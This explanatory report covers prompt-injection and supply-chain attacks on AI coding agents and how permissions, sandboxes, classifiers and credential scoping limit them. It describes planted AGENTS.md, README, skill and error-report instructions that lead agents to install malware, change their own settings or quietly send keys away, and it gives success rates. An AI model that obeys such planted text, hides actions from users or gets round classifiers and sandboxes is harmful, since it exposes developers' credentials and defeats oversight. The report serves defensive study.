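On 1 February 2026, Levi, a researcher at AltSec, found nine malicious skills that one account had published. They posed as updaters, command-line tools and trading bots, and some contained useful documentation. Each had a "Prerequisites" section that required an invented tool. The file repeated this requirement more than ten times, in the setup steps, the troubleshooting guide and the usage examples. On a Mac, the supposed tool was a program for stealing files. Levi examined the text inside the program and concluded that it could search the disk, copy files to the attacker's server and delete the originals.

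The nine skills had about 6,880 downloads, but Levi doesn't know how many agents ran the program. Levi argues that the repetition was a form of prompt injection, meant to overwhelm a model's safeguards. This is plausible, but Levi describes no test on an agent, and the repetition might persuade a person just as well.

In a wider campaign on the marketplace, skills listed fake prerequisites, which Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Month From Hell* (2026) describes as directions to users, not agents. Following them installed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect saved passwords. Even if investigators traced a stolen password to one of these skills, they would still have to find out whether the agent or its user had run the command.

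Google found a more direct attack in VirusTotal, its service for checking suspicious files. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) describe a skill with instructions for agents to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address as "maintenance", and not to mention this to the user. The request for secrecy is a clear warning sign, since nobody needs to hide routine maintenance from a machine's owner. No scanner had flagged the file in nearly two months. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra name no victim, and a file on VirusTotal may come from a victim, a researcher or an attacker checking whether scanners detect it.

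Another of Google's samples was a task file in a supposed coding challenge. When a developer opens the project in an editor, the file triggers a download of hidden code. Google links the file to a known attacker and notes similarities to campaigns that analysts often attribute to North Korea. The file was in a Cursor settings folder, but the attack doesn't depend on an AI agent, so it isn't evidence of prompt injection.

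Google also found two settings files that redirect Claude Code to unfamiliar servers. Unlike the attacks that redirect a user's own login, these files supply an API key, so a developer might install one knowingly to buy cheap access to the model. One of the services accepts only cryptocurrency and has no verifiable company behind it. Its operator could read any code or secrets that pass through, but the files don't prove that anyone has lost a credential.

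Legitimate documentation can also lead agents to malware. Some companies publish llms.txt files, which guide AI agents through their documentation. Pandex, an Israeli startup, searched for these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Schneier reports that on 120 sites the files pointed to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. Anyone could register those names and control what agents would install from them.

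Someone claimed a package name that appeared in the documentation of the software company Clerk and used it to distribute malware, according to Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*. Clerk has since fixed the problem, and it is unclear whether the package infected anyone.

Instructions from a familiar author can also be unsafe. According to The Hacker News, the crude instruction to delete a project's code, which Claude Code stopped, came from a library's own maintainer.

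### The file in the Downloads folder

The clearest case of an agent obeying a planted file comes from Forever Security, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents. In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, the company describes stopping a customer's coding agent mid-session as the agent tried to install function-color, a JavaScript package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the instruction near the end.

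Forever stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran. Nobody could explain how the file had reached the folder. Forever showed that a web page can save a file with that name to Downloads without a click, but did not establish that this had happened to the customer. The file could also have come from an archive the user had unpacked.

The agent followed the file's instructions, but no credential theft resulted, and it's uncertain what the package would have done on that machine. The package belonged to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), but the planted file started the installation with a macOS tool.

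Others have confirmed parts of Forever's account. The security company Checkmarx documented the package, and David found on 26 October that only a security placeholder remained on npm. The news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking but show a notification, while Brave asked for approval. These checks support Forever's description of the attack method, but Forever's account is the only evidence for the incident on the customer's machine.

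### Forever's later tests

Forever then tested the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. When the researchers opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then followed the installation instruction. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Help Net Security reports that most attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator, and that Forever ran the real package only once. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other folders would also run the attacker's command.

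The researchers say a short request to install the package gets refused, so the 13-kilobyte document's length and dull tone were part of the attack. A reader who skimmed the beginning would have seen nothing unusual.

The researchers tested Claude Code with their own file, which contained the fake company gateway. Claude Code switched to their server about half the time, and they used a captured login token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also got Claude Code to start a helper agent that let them run commands in the same session.

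VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes the 50% figure as the share of tests in which the researchers could run commands, whereas Help Net Security, which quotes the researchers, applies it to the redirected traffic. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the files had different wording and goals.

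### Is there anything to patch?

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. But browser makers warn users about known phishing pages, so a product that works as designed can still be improved. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI could exclude Downloads from the trusted folders or require approval before Codex changes its own settings. Either measure would make this attack harder, though the model would be just as likely to follow malicious instructions it reads.

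Neither company commented on the research, according to VPNLab.io, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Anthropic did respond to an earlier Forever report about the browsers built into coding assistants. In the report's demonstration, a developer asked an assistant to set up a project according to its README, then clicked a link to a file in the project. The file collected SSH keys, `.env` files and npm tokens from Forever's test machine.

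Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their products ask users whether they trust a project's folder, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). But Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed the day after Forever's. OpenAI had not answered Forever by late October. Gal Weizman, one of Forever's researchers, argues that the trust question protects nobody because an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone clicks "Trust".

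### Test code inside real companies

Two other groups have observed agents in real companies following outside instructions, although the code they ran was harmless. Pandex registered a handful of the unclaimed names it had found and published packages that contacted its server when they ran. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more contacts followed.

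The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Nobody had planted an instruction, so this wasn't prompt injection. But an attacker who had claimed the same names first could have run code on the same machines, with access to whatever credentials the agents could reach.

Pandex also ran its own tests with a one-line request to build a project using a vendor's documentation. The request didn't mention the llms.txt file or the package. GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, on medium effort, ran it 30% of the time.

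The security company Tenet put fake error reports in Sentry, a service that collects reports of software faults. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* explains that each report included a command under the heading "Resolution", formatted like Sentry's own advice. If a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent would run the command. In a trial that ended on 17 June 2026, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. As with a README, the agent opens an error report because the user's task calls for it, and the report can plausibly contain commands.

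### Thefts with a known or suspected link to an agent

The confirmed theft closest to this attack involved Cline, a coding agent. In early 2026, an attacker put an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, a public problem report. An AI bot that sorted these reports followed the instruction, which gave the attacker the token for publishing Cline on npm, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The attacker then published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The number of machines may be lower than the source's title suggests, because one machine can download a package more than once.

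In the Cline case, an attacker stole a valuable credential by planting text for an AI agent to read. But the agent was sorting problem reports, not installing software, and the text was not in a setup document. The developers who then installed the altered version of Cline didn't need to be using an agent.

Another reported theft is harder to classify. ReversingLabs, a security company, describes malicious packages from the hacking group Famous Chollima that have fooled coding agents more often than people. In February, a code change added the packages to an automated cryptocurrency trading agent, and the malicious code leaked credentials that gave access to the user's wallets. Because the code itself stole the credentials, the case resembles the README attack only if text in a document led an agent to add the packages.

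*Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack*, from The CyberSec Guru, offers still weaker evidence. It describes a hack and a poisoned skill file that was reportedly found afterwards, which doesn't establish that an agent followed the file's instructions or that the file caused the loss. The Nx attack worked differently because, according to Snyk, malware already on the machine sent instructions to AI tools.

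None of these cases is a confirmed theft of credentials through a README.

### How common are planted instructions?

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Early reports counted 341 on OpenClaw's marketplace. By 16 February 2026 the count exceeded 800, roughly a fifth of the marketplace, according to Intelligibberish. A month later, Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (2026) put the total at 1,184. These totals are second-hand, and investigators may have defined "malicious" differently. By contrast, the *MalSkills* scan confirmed only one malicious file in 375.

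A campaign against one marketplace could explain much of this difference. One attacker can publish many near-copies of the same skill, as Levi's nine examples show, which raises the malicious share of the marketplace without necessarily reaching many users. OpenClaw has also since started working with VirusTotal to scan skills, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*.

The most relevant count for public repositories comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, which found 43 attacks in text hidden from human readers on GitHub. That count excludes instructions in plain view, which several of the demonstrations used. Pandex measured a different weakness, finding that about 2% of the domains it checked had documentation that pointed to an unclaimed name. This gives attackers an opportunity but does not show that an attack occurred.

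Google reports that the number of skill files submitted to VirusTotal with risky or malicious instructions has risen steadily since the start of 2026. It gives no numbers and cautions that not all of the files were harmful. Such submissions would also rise as skills became more popular, even if the malicious share stayed the same.

Forever's figures measure exposure to the attack. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but these customers are companies, so this doesn't mean that half of all developers do. Claude Code had started in that folder more than 1,300 times on customers' machines, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser.

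Forever's report describes only one malicious file, which suggests that the attack is rare even among people with this habit. But the file was aimed at Codex, and Forever may not have detected or published every case.

### Why thefts are hard to trace

Copying a key leaves the original in place, so its owner may notice nothing until someone uses the stolen copy, and may then be unable to tell how it leaked. GitGuardian's data showed that copies of one secret are often stored in several places on a machine, and many programs could have read one of them. The attacker can also edit the README or a linked page, or withdraw the package, before anyone investigates.

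ThreatDown warns that a malicious skill can write instructions into an agent's memory files, where they may remain after the user deletes the skill. An investigator could then find an agent that leaks secrets but no malicious skill on the machine.

An agent installing a package can look to a company's security software like a developer doing ordinary work. Pandex could identify the agents because its packages recorded which programs had started them, but a real thief has no reason to give the victim such a record. To prove that a README caused a theft, an investigator would need the README's text from the day of the theft, a log of the agent reading it before acting, and evidence that the secret left the machine.

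Companies that sell monitoring are well placed to collect these records, which helps explain why they find so many of the cases. Forever could trace the installation order to the Downloads folder because its software was monitoring the agent. Monitoring companies also benefit from the publicity, as do most of the companies behind the demonstrations.

Monitoring companies are also more likely to report attempts than thefts, because their software, when it works, stops the agent before it sends out the secret, as it did in the Forever case. A successful theft is more likely on a machine where nobody was recording what the agent read, so the lack of a confirmed README theft in these reports is only weak evidence that none has happened.

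## How agent permissions limit the damage

Victims may never learn how a secret leaked, so the most useful controls act before or during a theft. Approval prompts, command allowlists, folder trust and review by a second model control whether an action may start. File limits, network limits and separate machines restrict what a running program can reach. Anthropic explains that permission decisions in Claude Code depend largely on the text of a command, while the operating system enforces the sandbox even if the command does more than its name suggests.

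### The transfer that OpenDevin could not finish

Kao and colleagues provide the clearest measured case of a limit preventing theft after the model had failed. OpenDevin tried to make the transfer that the planted instruction called for, but its container's network block stopped the theft at the last of the five steps.

The researchers call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". They were testing whether agents can recognise a harmful setup instruction, and OpenDevin failed to. It would probably have leaked the file over an open connection, as Anthropic's computer-use agent did.

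Kao and colleagues judged success in their main experiment by whether the secret reached the attacker, which is also what matters to a defender. By that measure, the attack on OpenDevin failed. A more persuasive README wouldn't have helped the attacker, because the network block didn't depend on how the instruction was worded. But the protection lasts only as long as the block does, and most installations need some network access.

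### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop a theft after the agent has accepted the instruction but before it finds, reads or sends the secret. Anthropic says that Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval before it edits files, runs tests or executes commands, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. Kao and colleagues recommend that agents show users any action that would send a local file over the network. Seeing the file and its destination lets a user make an informed decision, whereas the name of a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

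Permission prompts interrupt the user's work, and people respond by approving more at once or reading less. Odson and Morris describe how this approval fatigue develops in Cursor, which offers to run a new command once or add it to the allowlist. People use Cursor to save time, so most will permanently allow simple commands such as listing a folder. Cursor sometimes runs these commands through a general-purpose program that can launch any other command. Allowing that program gives the agent the broad permission that Odson and Morris's attack needed.

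Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these are shares of all users, about half of users had a very broad rule. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about a quarter did. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

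In a controlled experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but that is weaker evidence of carelessness, because a careful person would also approve most prompts if most commands were safe.

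The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The experiment therefore can't give a precise rate for real developers, but the drop during a session supports Odson and Morris's account of fatigue.

### Command allowlists

A command allowlist lets the user approve particular commands in advance, which reduces the number of prompts. It interrupts a theft only if the attacker needs a command that isn't on the list. A rule that allows every Python command gives little protection. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't apply such rules in auto mode.

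Even a narrow permission rule can allow a theft. Once a user approves a project's test command, Claude Code can keep a rule that allows it and normally runs the command without further review. But the command runs code written by the project's author, which the user has not approved. In *Beyond the Payload*, an ordinary test command was enough to start the thefts.

Rules that forbid commands have a similar limit, because Claude Code matches them against the command as written, and a differently worded command can do the same thing. Anthropic recommends its sandbox for network restrictions that don't depend on a command's wording.

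An allowlist is stronger if the agent can't ask for exceptions. Claude Code has a mode, intended for build servers and other restricted environments, that denies every action that would otherwise need the user's approval. Someone then has to list the necessary commands in advance, which is practical for a company's own software but difficult for an unfamiliar project.

### Trusting a folder

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder the first time they start an interactive session there. Codex may stay in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The trust question can interrupt the first step of a theft by keeping a project's instruction files from loading automatically.

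Claude Code's folder trust prompt offers much less protection against instructions in a README. The agent opens the README because the user's task requires it, and the user has to trust the folder to get the task done. A developer who asks for a new project from inside a trusted folder may not see the prompt, because Claude Code extends trust to subfolders.

No study in this literature measures how many thefts the question prevents. Answering it takes one click, but the question gives the user little information about whether the project is safe. Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands in folders under version control, and read-only mode elsewhere. Version control makes it easier to undo the agent's changes, but a project cloned from a stranger is also under version control, so the agent would get the same permissions there.

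Limiting what a project can change after the user trusts it is a more dependable protection. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would start the session in auto mode, skip permission checks or turn off the sandbox's file restrictions. The file can still loosen some other sandbox settings unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory.

### Review by a second model

Automatic review replaces many approval prompts with a second model that allows or blocks actions. Like an approval prompt, it can stop a theft after the agent has accepted the instruction, but it doesn't rely on a user who may tire of reviewing requests.

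In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a classifier, receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions but not the contents of files the agent has read. Instructions in a README therefore can't reach the classifier directly. It does receive CLAUDE.md content, so a file of that name in an unfamiliar project is worth reading before the session starts. A separate check scans incoming text for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

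By default, the classifier blocks commands that download and run code, send sensitive data to outside addresses or redirect a service's traffic to an unrelated server. It lets the agent read a `.env` file and send a key to the service the key belongs to. In the Tidemark example, these rules would let the agent use the weather key with the weather service but should stop it from sending the settings file to the support address. The classifier also lets the agent install the dependencies a project declares. If a stranger wrote the project, the stranger also chose its dependencies, so this rule offers little protection against a poisoned package.

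Codex's version is narrower because it reviews only actions that already needed approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether an action can cross the sandbox boundary. It checks for risks including data theft and searches for credentials. It doesn't review a command that reads a credential file without leaving the sandbox, but it would review a later attempt to send the contents out.

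The classifier in Claude Code blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in Anthropic's experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Adding a tired human to the classifier therefore gains very little. But a reviewer that rejected every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

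Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

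In a third test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection, ten in each of 72 scenarios. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models on average, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the classifier to block. Because the test covered only 72 scenarios, zero successes is still compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

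Any effect of permissions is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Full access also turns off the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. The test used a browser connection, not setup documents, and Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, commissioned it.

Documentation has misled automatic reviewers, as the AI Now Institute demonstrated in July 2026, and sandboxes have had security flaws of their own.

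Automatic review adds some delay and, on some accounts, extra charges, and it sometimes blocks legitimate work. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can state a limit in the conversation, such as not uploading anything, and the classifier will block actions that break it. But the limit can disappear if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. As with other written security rules, a user who wants a guarantee needs an enforced restriction.

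### Limits on reading files

File limits interrupt the fourth step, when the agent or a program it started tries to read the secret. They have to cover reading as well as writing. A write restriction can stop an agent from deleting the user's documents or changing the files that run when a terminal opens, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying a key, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

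*OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) shows that an agent can copy credentials when its sandbox limits where commands can write but not what they can read. The user asked Codex only to say hello, in a mode that runs without approval prompts. An instruction in AGENTS.md led Codex to copy the user's Amazon keys to a temporary folder first. Waizman also read an npm token and the settings that reveal where Git stores its credentials.

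Codex had no network access by default, so the keys stayed on the machine. Waizman calls the attack exfiltration, but under those settings it stopped before sending the keys out. A copied key is still a risk because another program could send it later, or the developer could publish it by accident if the copy is in the project folder.

Current versions of Codex refuse that instruction because the model recognises the path of a credential file. This makes the second step less likely to succeed but doesn't change what the sandbox can read. Users can also block Codex from reading chosen files while it continues to edit the project.

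Claude Code's sandbox has the same weakness by default. It has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name the files themselves or block a whole directory, such as the home directory. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. A sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules.

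One setting makes the file tools refuse reads outside the working folders and keeps sandboxed commands out of the home directory, with some exceptions. In auto mode, Claude Code offers to turn this setting on the first time the file tools try to read something outside those folders. If the user chooses to allow such reads permanently, Claude Code doesn't ask again.

Restricting the agent to reading files in the working folder can break legitimate work, such as downloading private code with an SSH key stored elsewhere. The agent can also still read the project's own `.env` file, because that file is inside the folder.

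### Limits on network destinations

Network limits interrupt the fifth step. They can also stop a setup script from downloading harmful code, which the script in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration did. Codex turns network access off for commands by default, so an ordinary package installation needs approval. If the user approves it, any code the package runs during installation may also be able to use the connection.

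A list of permitted destinations is usually more practical than blocking all network access. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a program that checks each destination against the list, which starts empty. A developer could permit only the package registry, and a script that tried to contact an unlisted server would trigger a prompt or fail. Codex has a similar feature, but it is off by default, and turning on network access without it gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

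A permitted destination can still receive stolen data. A rule that allows github.com covers the whole site, including an attacker's accounts, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data out. By default, Claude Code's check doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't tell a download of the project from an upload of the user's keys. The Shai-Hulud worm put stolen secrets in GitHub repositories. A company that runs its own package registry can permit a much narrower address.

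File and network limits also protect each other. Anthropic notes that a compromised agent with an open network could send out SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain the network.

Some programs can't work within these limits. Most database tools can't connect because they don't use the sandbox's traffic checker, and Docker doesn't run inside the sandbox. When a command fails, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. Approving this removes both limits for that command, and an existing rule that allows the command can approve the retry without a prompt. Users can turn these retries off, which is sensible for an unfamiliar project.

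### Disposable containers and virtual machines

Running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds no personal credentials can interrupt the third step, because the agent has none to find. If an attacker gains control of the container or virtual machine, as Hall and Engelbrecht did with a developer's machine, the user can delete it and start again. Limiting its network access adds protection at the fifth step.

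Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file and web tools or some helper programs. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar enclosure, so that one boundary covers them all.

A development container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside one, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own login. OpenAI's example container keeps Codex settings and command history between sessions, so it isn't fully disposable. Mounting the home directory in a container also exposes the secrets that the container was meant to exclude.

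Vendors' cloud services can provide the separate machine. Anthropic runs each Claude Code cloud session in its own virtual machine, limits network access by default and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside that machine. Codex's cloud service allows network access while it installs dependencies, then turns that access off by default before the agent starts work. This stops the agent from sending data out, but a poisoned package could still act during installation.

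Separate machines take time to prepare, and some users need the program on their own computer. Those users can test the installation on a disposable machine first, but a program that behaves well there may behave differently on a machine with real credentials.

### Current defaults

The table compares the two products with the most detailed vendor documentation. The Codex column describes the product as of June 2026, except for the file-reading entry, which comes from Waizman's test in July.

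| Default | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves risky actions | A classifier, in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | The user |
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Files that commands can read | Whatever the user can read | Credential files remained readable |
| Where commands can write | No operating-system limit beyond the user's own | The project folder and temporary folders |
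| Network access for commands | No sandbox limit | Off |

Claude Code relies mainly on a classifier model's judgement by default, while Codex relies mainly on a technical limit. Classifier approval became Claude Code's built-in default on every plan with version 2.1.283, but sessions that run without a user start in Manual mode and deny anything nobody has approved in advance. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox makes it more like Codex, but the sandbox doesn't run on native Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has told Claude Code to stop instead.

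Evidence about Cursor and Gemini CLI is older. In May 2026, Odson and Morris found that Cursor asked before running any terminal command that wasn't on the user's allowlist. Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default in mid-2025. Either product may have changed since.

### Testing whether a permission is necessary

All these controls require someone to decide what a project should be allowed to do. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding this by experiment. Its system tests instruction files such as AGENTS.md by removing the permissions a file requests, one at a time, and checking whether the agent can still do the user's task.

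A language model first lists the permissions that the file's instructions require. In the researchers' example, the user wants to rename a function, but the file also tells the agent to upload an archive. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to an outside server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then once with each permission removed in turn, so a file that requires n permissions takes n + 1 runs. The agent sees the same instructions each time.

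Call the full set of allowed actions A and the set that remains after removing permission p A₋ₚ. Aletheia labels p unnecessary if three conditions hold:

- The finished work passes its tests when the agent has A.
- The finished work passes the same tests when the agent has only A₋ₚ.
- A₋ₚ is strictly smaller than A.

Removing an agent's permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder, so a successful run afterward doesn't show whether the task needs that file. The tests must also come from someone other than the author of the instruction file, because an attacker who wrote both could define uploading credentials as part of the task.

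Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files from AIShellJack and three of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Testing a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost about 22 cents. But every test used GPT-5.5 and the same small renaming task, which needs so few permissions that almost any attack's actions would look unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other tasks or models.

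Installation would be a harder test, because setup often requires downloads, scripts and keys. The method should still flag Tidemark's registration step, but it would probably miss Hall and Engelbrecht's package, which didn't work without its dangerous command. The run with all permissions also lets an attack proceed, so it needs an environment with no real secrets.

Malicious files are presumably rare, so even a false-alarm rate of 3.5% would make most alarms false. But a user can respond to an alarm by withholding the permission instead of rejecting the project, and the experiment has already shown that the task can succeed without it. The user then doesn't have to decide whether the author meant harm. Withholding several permissions at once requires another run, because the agent may succeed without either one of two editing tools but fail without both.

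## How scoping secrets limits the damage

A planted instruction may get past a careful model, a tired user and an imperfect sandbox. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never go away completely, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The NCSC contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into the text a website sends to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat that text purely as data, but language models have no equivalent setting.

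Secret scoping limits what an agent can give away, on the assumption that it will sometimes obey a malicious README. It restricts which credentials a process can reach, what each one permits and how long it works. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security software vendor Sophos, distinguishes between keeping credentials out of the text sent to the model's provider and keeping them out of the agent's environment. Only keeping them out of the environment protects against a malicious setup script, which can steal a key even if the model never sees it.

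### Starting the agent without inherited secrets

The simplest measure is to let an agent inherit fewer environment variables. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex does this in several steps. Codex filters variables by name, unless the user has turned this filter off, and then removes any others the user has excluded. If the user has listed permitted names, Codex drops all other variables. Finally, it adds any values the user has set explicitly.

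A list of permitted names is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also removes secrets whose names don't look sensitive. But the values added at the end override every filter, so a developer who puts a real key there to get one build working exposes it to every command the agent runs.

These filters don't cover files. In *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (2026), Vaughan notes that Codex can still open a `.env` file as text and pass its contents to the model. Vaughan recommends removing such files from the project and describes agent-env, a small program that can load encrypted secrets into memory and start the agent with them as environment variables. This removes the readable file but gives the secrets to the agent. The filters stop the agent's commands from inheriting these variables, but that also means the project's own program doesn't receive them when the agent tries to run it.

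The same problem affects one recommendation in the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. OWASP tells developers to keep secrets in environment variables, vaults or encrypted stores, and never in project files that AI tools can read. That helps protect secrets from an agent that reads the project folder. But the attack on Gemini CLI sent out every environment variable, so moving a key from a file to a variable would have made that theft easier. A vault is safer than a variable, provided the agent can't open it.

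Claude Code's sandbox can remove chosen environment variables before a command runs. According to Anthropic, a separate setting strips credentials from every program that Claude Code starts, with or without the sandbox.

Many installations still work under these restrictions, because the packages are public and the program will start with a placeholder key. If a step fails because it needs a real key, the user can consider whether that need is legitimate before supplying one. The agent may also search for a key itself, as Antigravity's did when its file-reading tool couldn't open a `.env` file. Removing inherited variables therefore works best on a machine that holds no other secrets.

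### Separating installation from work that needs credentials

Codex's cloud service makes some credentials available only during setup. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex runs the user's setup script in a container with internet access. The script can use any values the user has stored as "secrets", but Codex removes them before the agent starts work, so an agent that later obeys a malicious README can't send them out. Values stored as "environment variables" remain available throughout, so a credential is protected this way only if the user stores it as a secret.

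A poisoned package could still steal the secrets, because the setup script would install it before Codex removed them.

A setup script can also save a copy of a secret that remains in the container after Codex removes the original. For example, in the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user whose project depended on private repositories needed the script to put a GitHub token in Git's settings. Codex can reuse a saved container for up to 12 hours, so a script that saves a token should delete it before finishing.

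Some projects need their credentials while the agent is working. In the thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user explains that their Python program calls several language models, so the agent can't run it without the keys. In *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a Cursor user reports that the cloud agent's setup command couldn't see their npm token, but the agent could, and it installed the private packages when asked. This exposed the token to an agent that might read a malicious README.

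*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends dividing work so that each part lacks at least one element of the lethal trifecta. For an installation, the agent could read the documentation and install the packages in a container with no secrets. The developer could then inspect the result and supply the credentials in a separate session that doesn't read outside text. This takes extra time, and any malicious code still in the project could steal the credentials once the developer supplies them.

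### Tokens limited by resource, action and lifetime

Some installations need a credential, for example to download a private library. In joint guidance, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed. They also recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

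To follow this advice for a private library, a developer would:

1. Identify the repository that holds the library.
2. Create a token that can read that repository and do nothing else.
3. Set the token to expire in an hour.
4. Give the token to the container where the agent is working.
5. Revoke it as soon as the installation finishes.

If a token can only read one library and expires within a day, a thief who steals it can copy that library but can't change it, open other projects or use the token the next day. GitHub lets users restrict a token to chosen repositories and permissions, npm offers read-only tokens, and Amazon issues cloud keys that expire automatically.

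Limiting what a credential allows matters because installers mostly download files, while developers' everyday credentials often permit much more. Waizman argues that Codex doesn't need to read the Amazon, Git or npm credential files for standard development work.

An expiry time only helps if the thief can't renew the token. If the container also holds a login that can issue new tokens, the thief can use it to get around the one-hour limit, so the login should stay on another machine. Very short lifetimes can cause a slow installation to fail halfway through, which may tempt developers to go back to their permanent keys.

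### A proxy that attaches the credential

Even a narrowly scoped credential can be stolen if the agent can read it. Anthropic therefore suggests running a proxy outside the agent's environment to add the credential to the agent's requests, so the agent can use the service without seeing the credential. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same approach for third-party credentials and warns that the agent's code can read any secret placed in the agent's environment, even one that came from a secure store.

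Claude Code can do this for sandboxed commands through a feature called masking:

1. Claude Code gives the command a placeholder instead of the real secret.
2. The command sends a request that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks where it is going.
4. If that destination may receive the secret, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value and forwards the request.

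Masking would protect the weather key used by Tidemark, the imaginary tide-chart program whose README included an instruction for the agent to send the program's settings file to a support address. The file would contain a placeholder instead of the key, so the support address would receive a useless string. Tidemark could still get its forecasts, because the proxy would supply the real key to the weather service.

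That result depends on the user naming the weather service as the only destination for the key. If the user names no destination, the proxy inserts the real key in requests to every site the sandbox allows. If those sites included the support address, the proxy could put the real key back into the stolen file as it was sent. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files, so a malicious repository can't use them to add its author's server as a destination.

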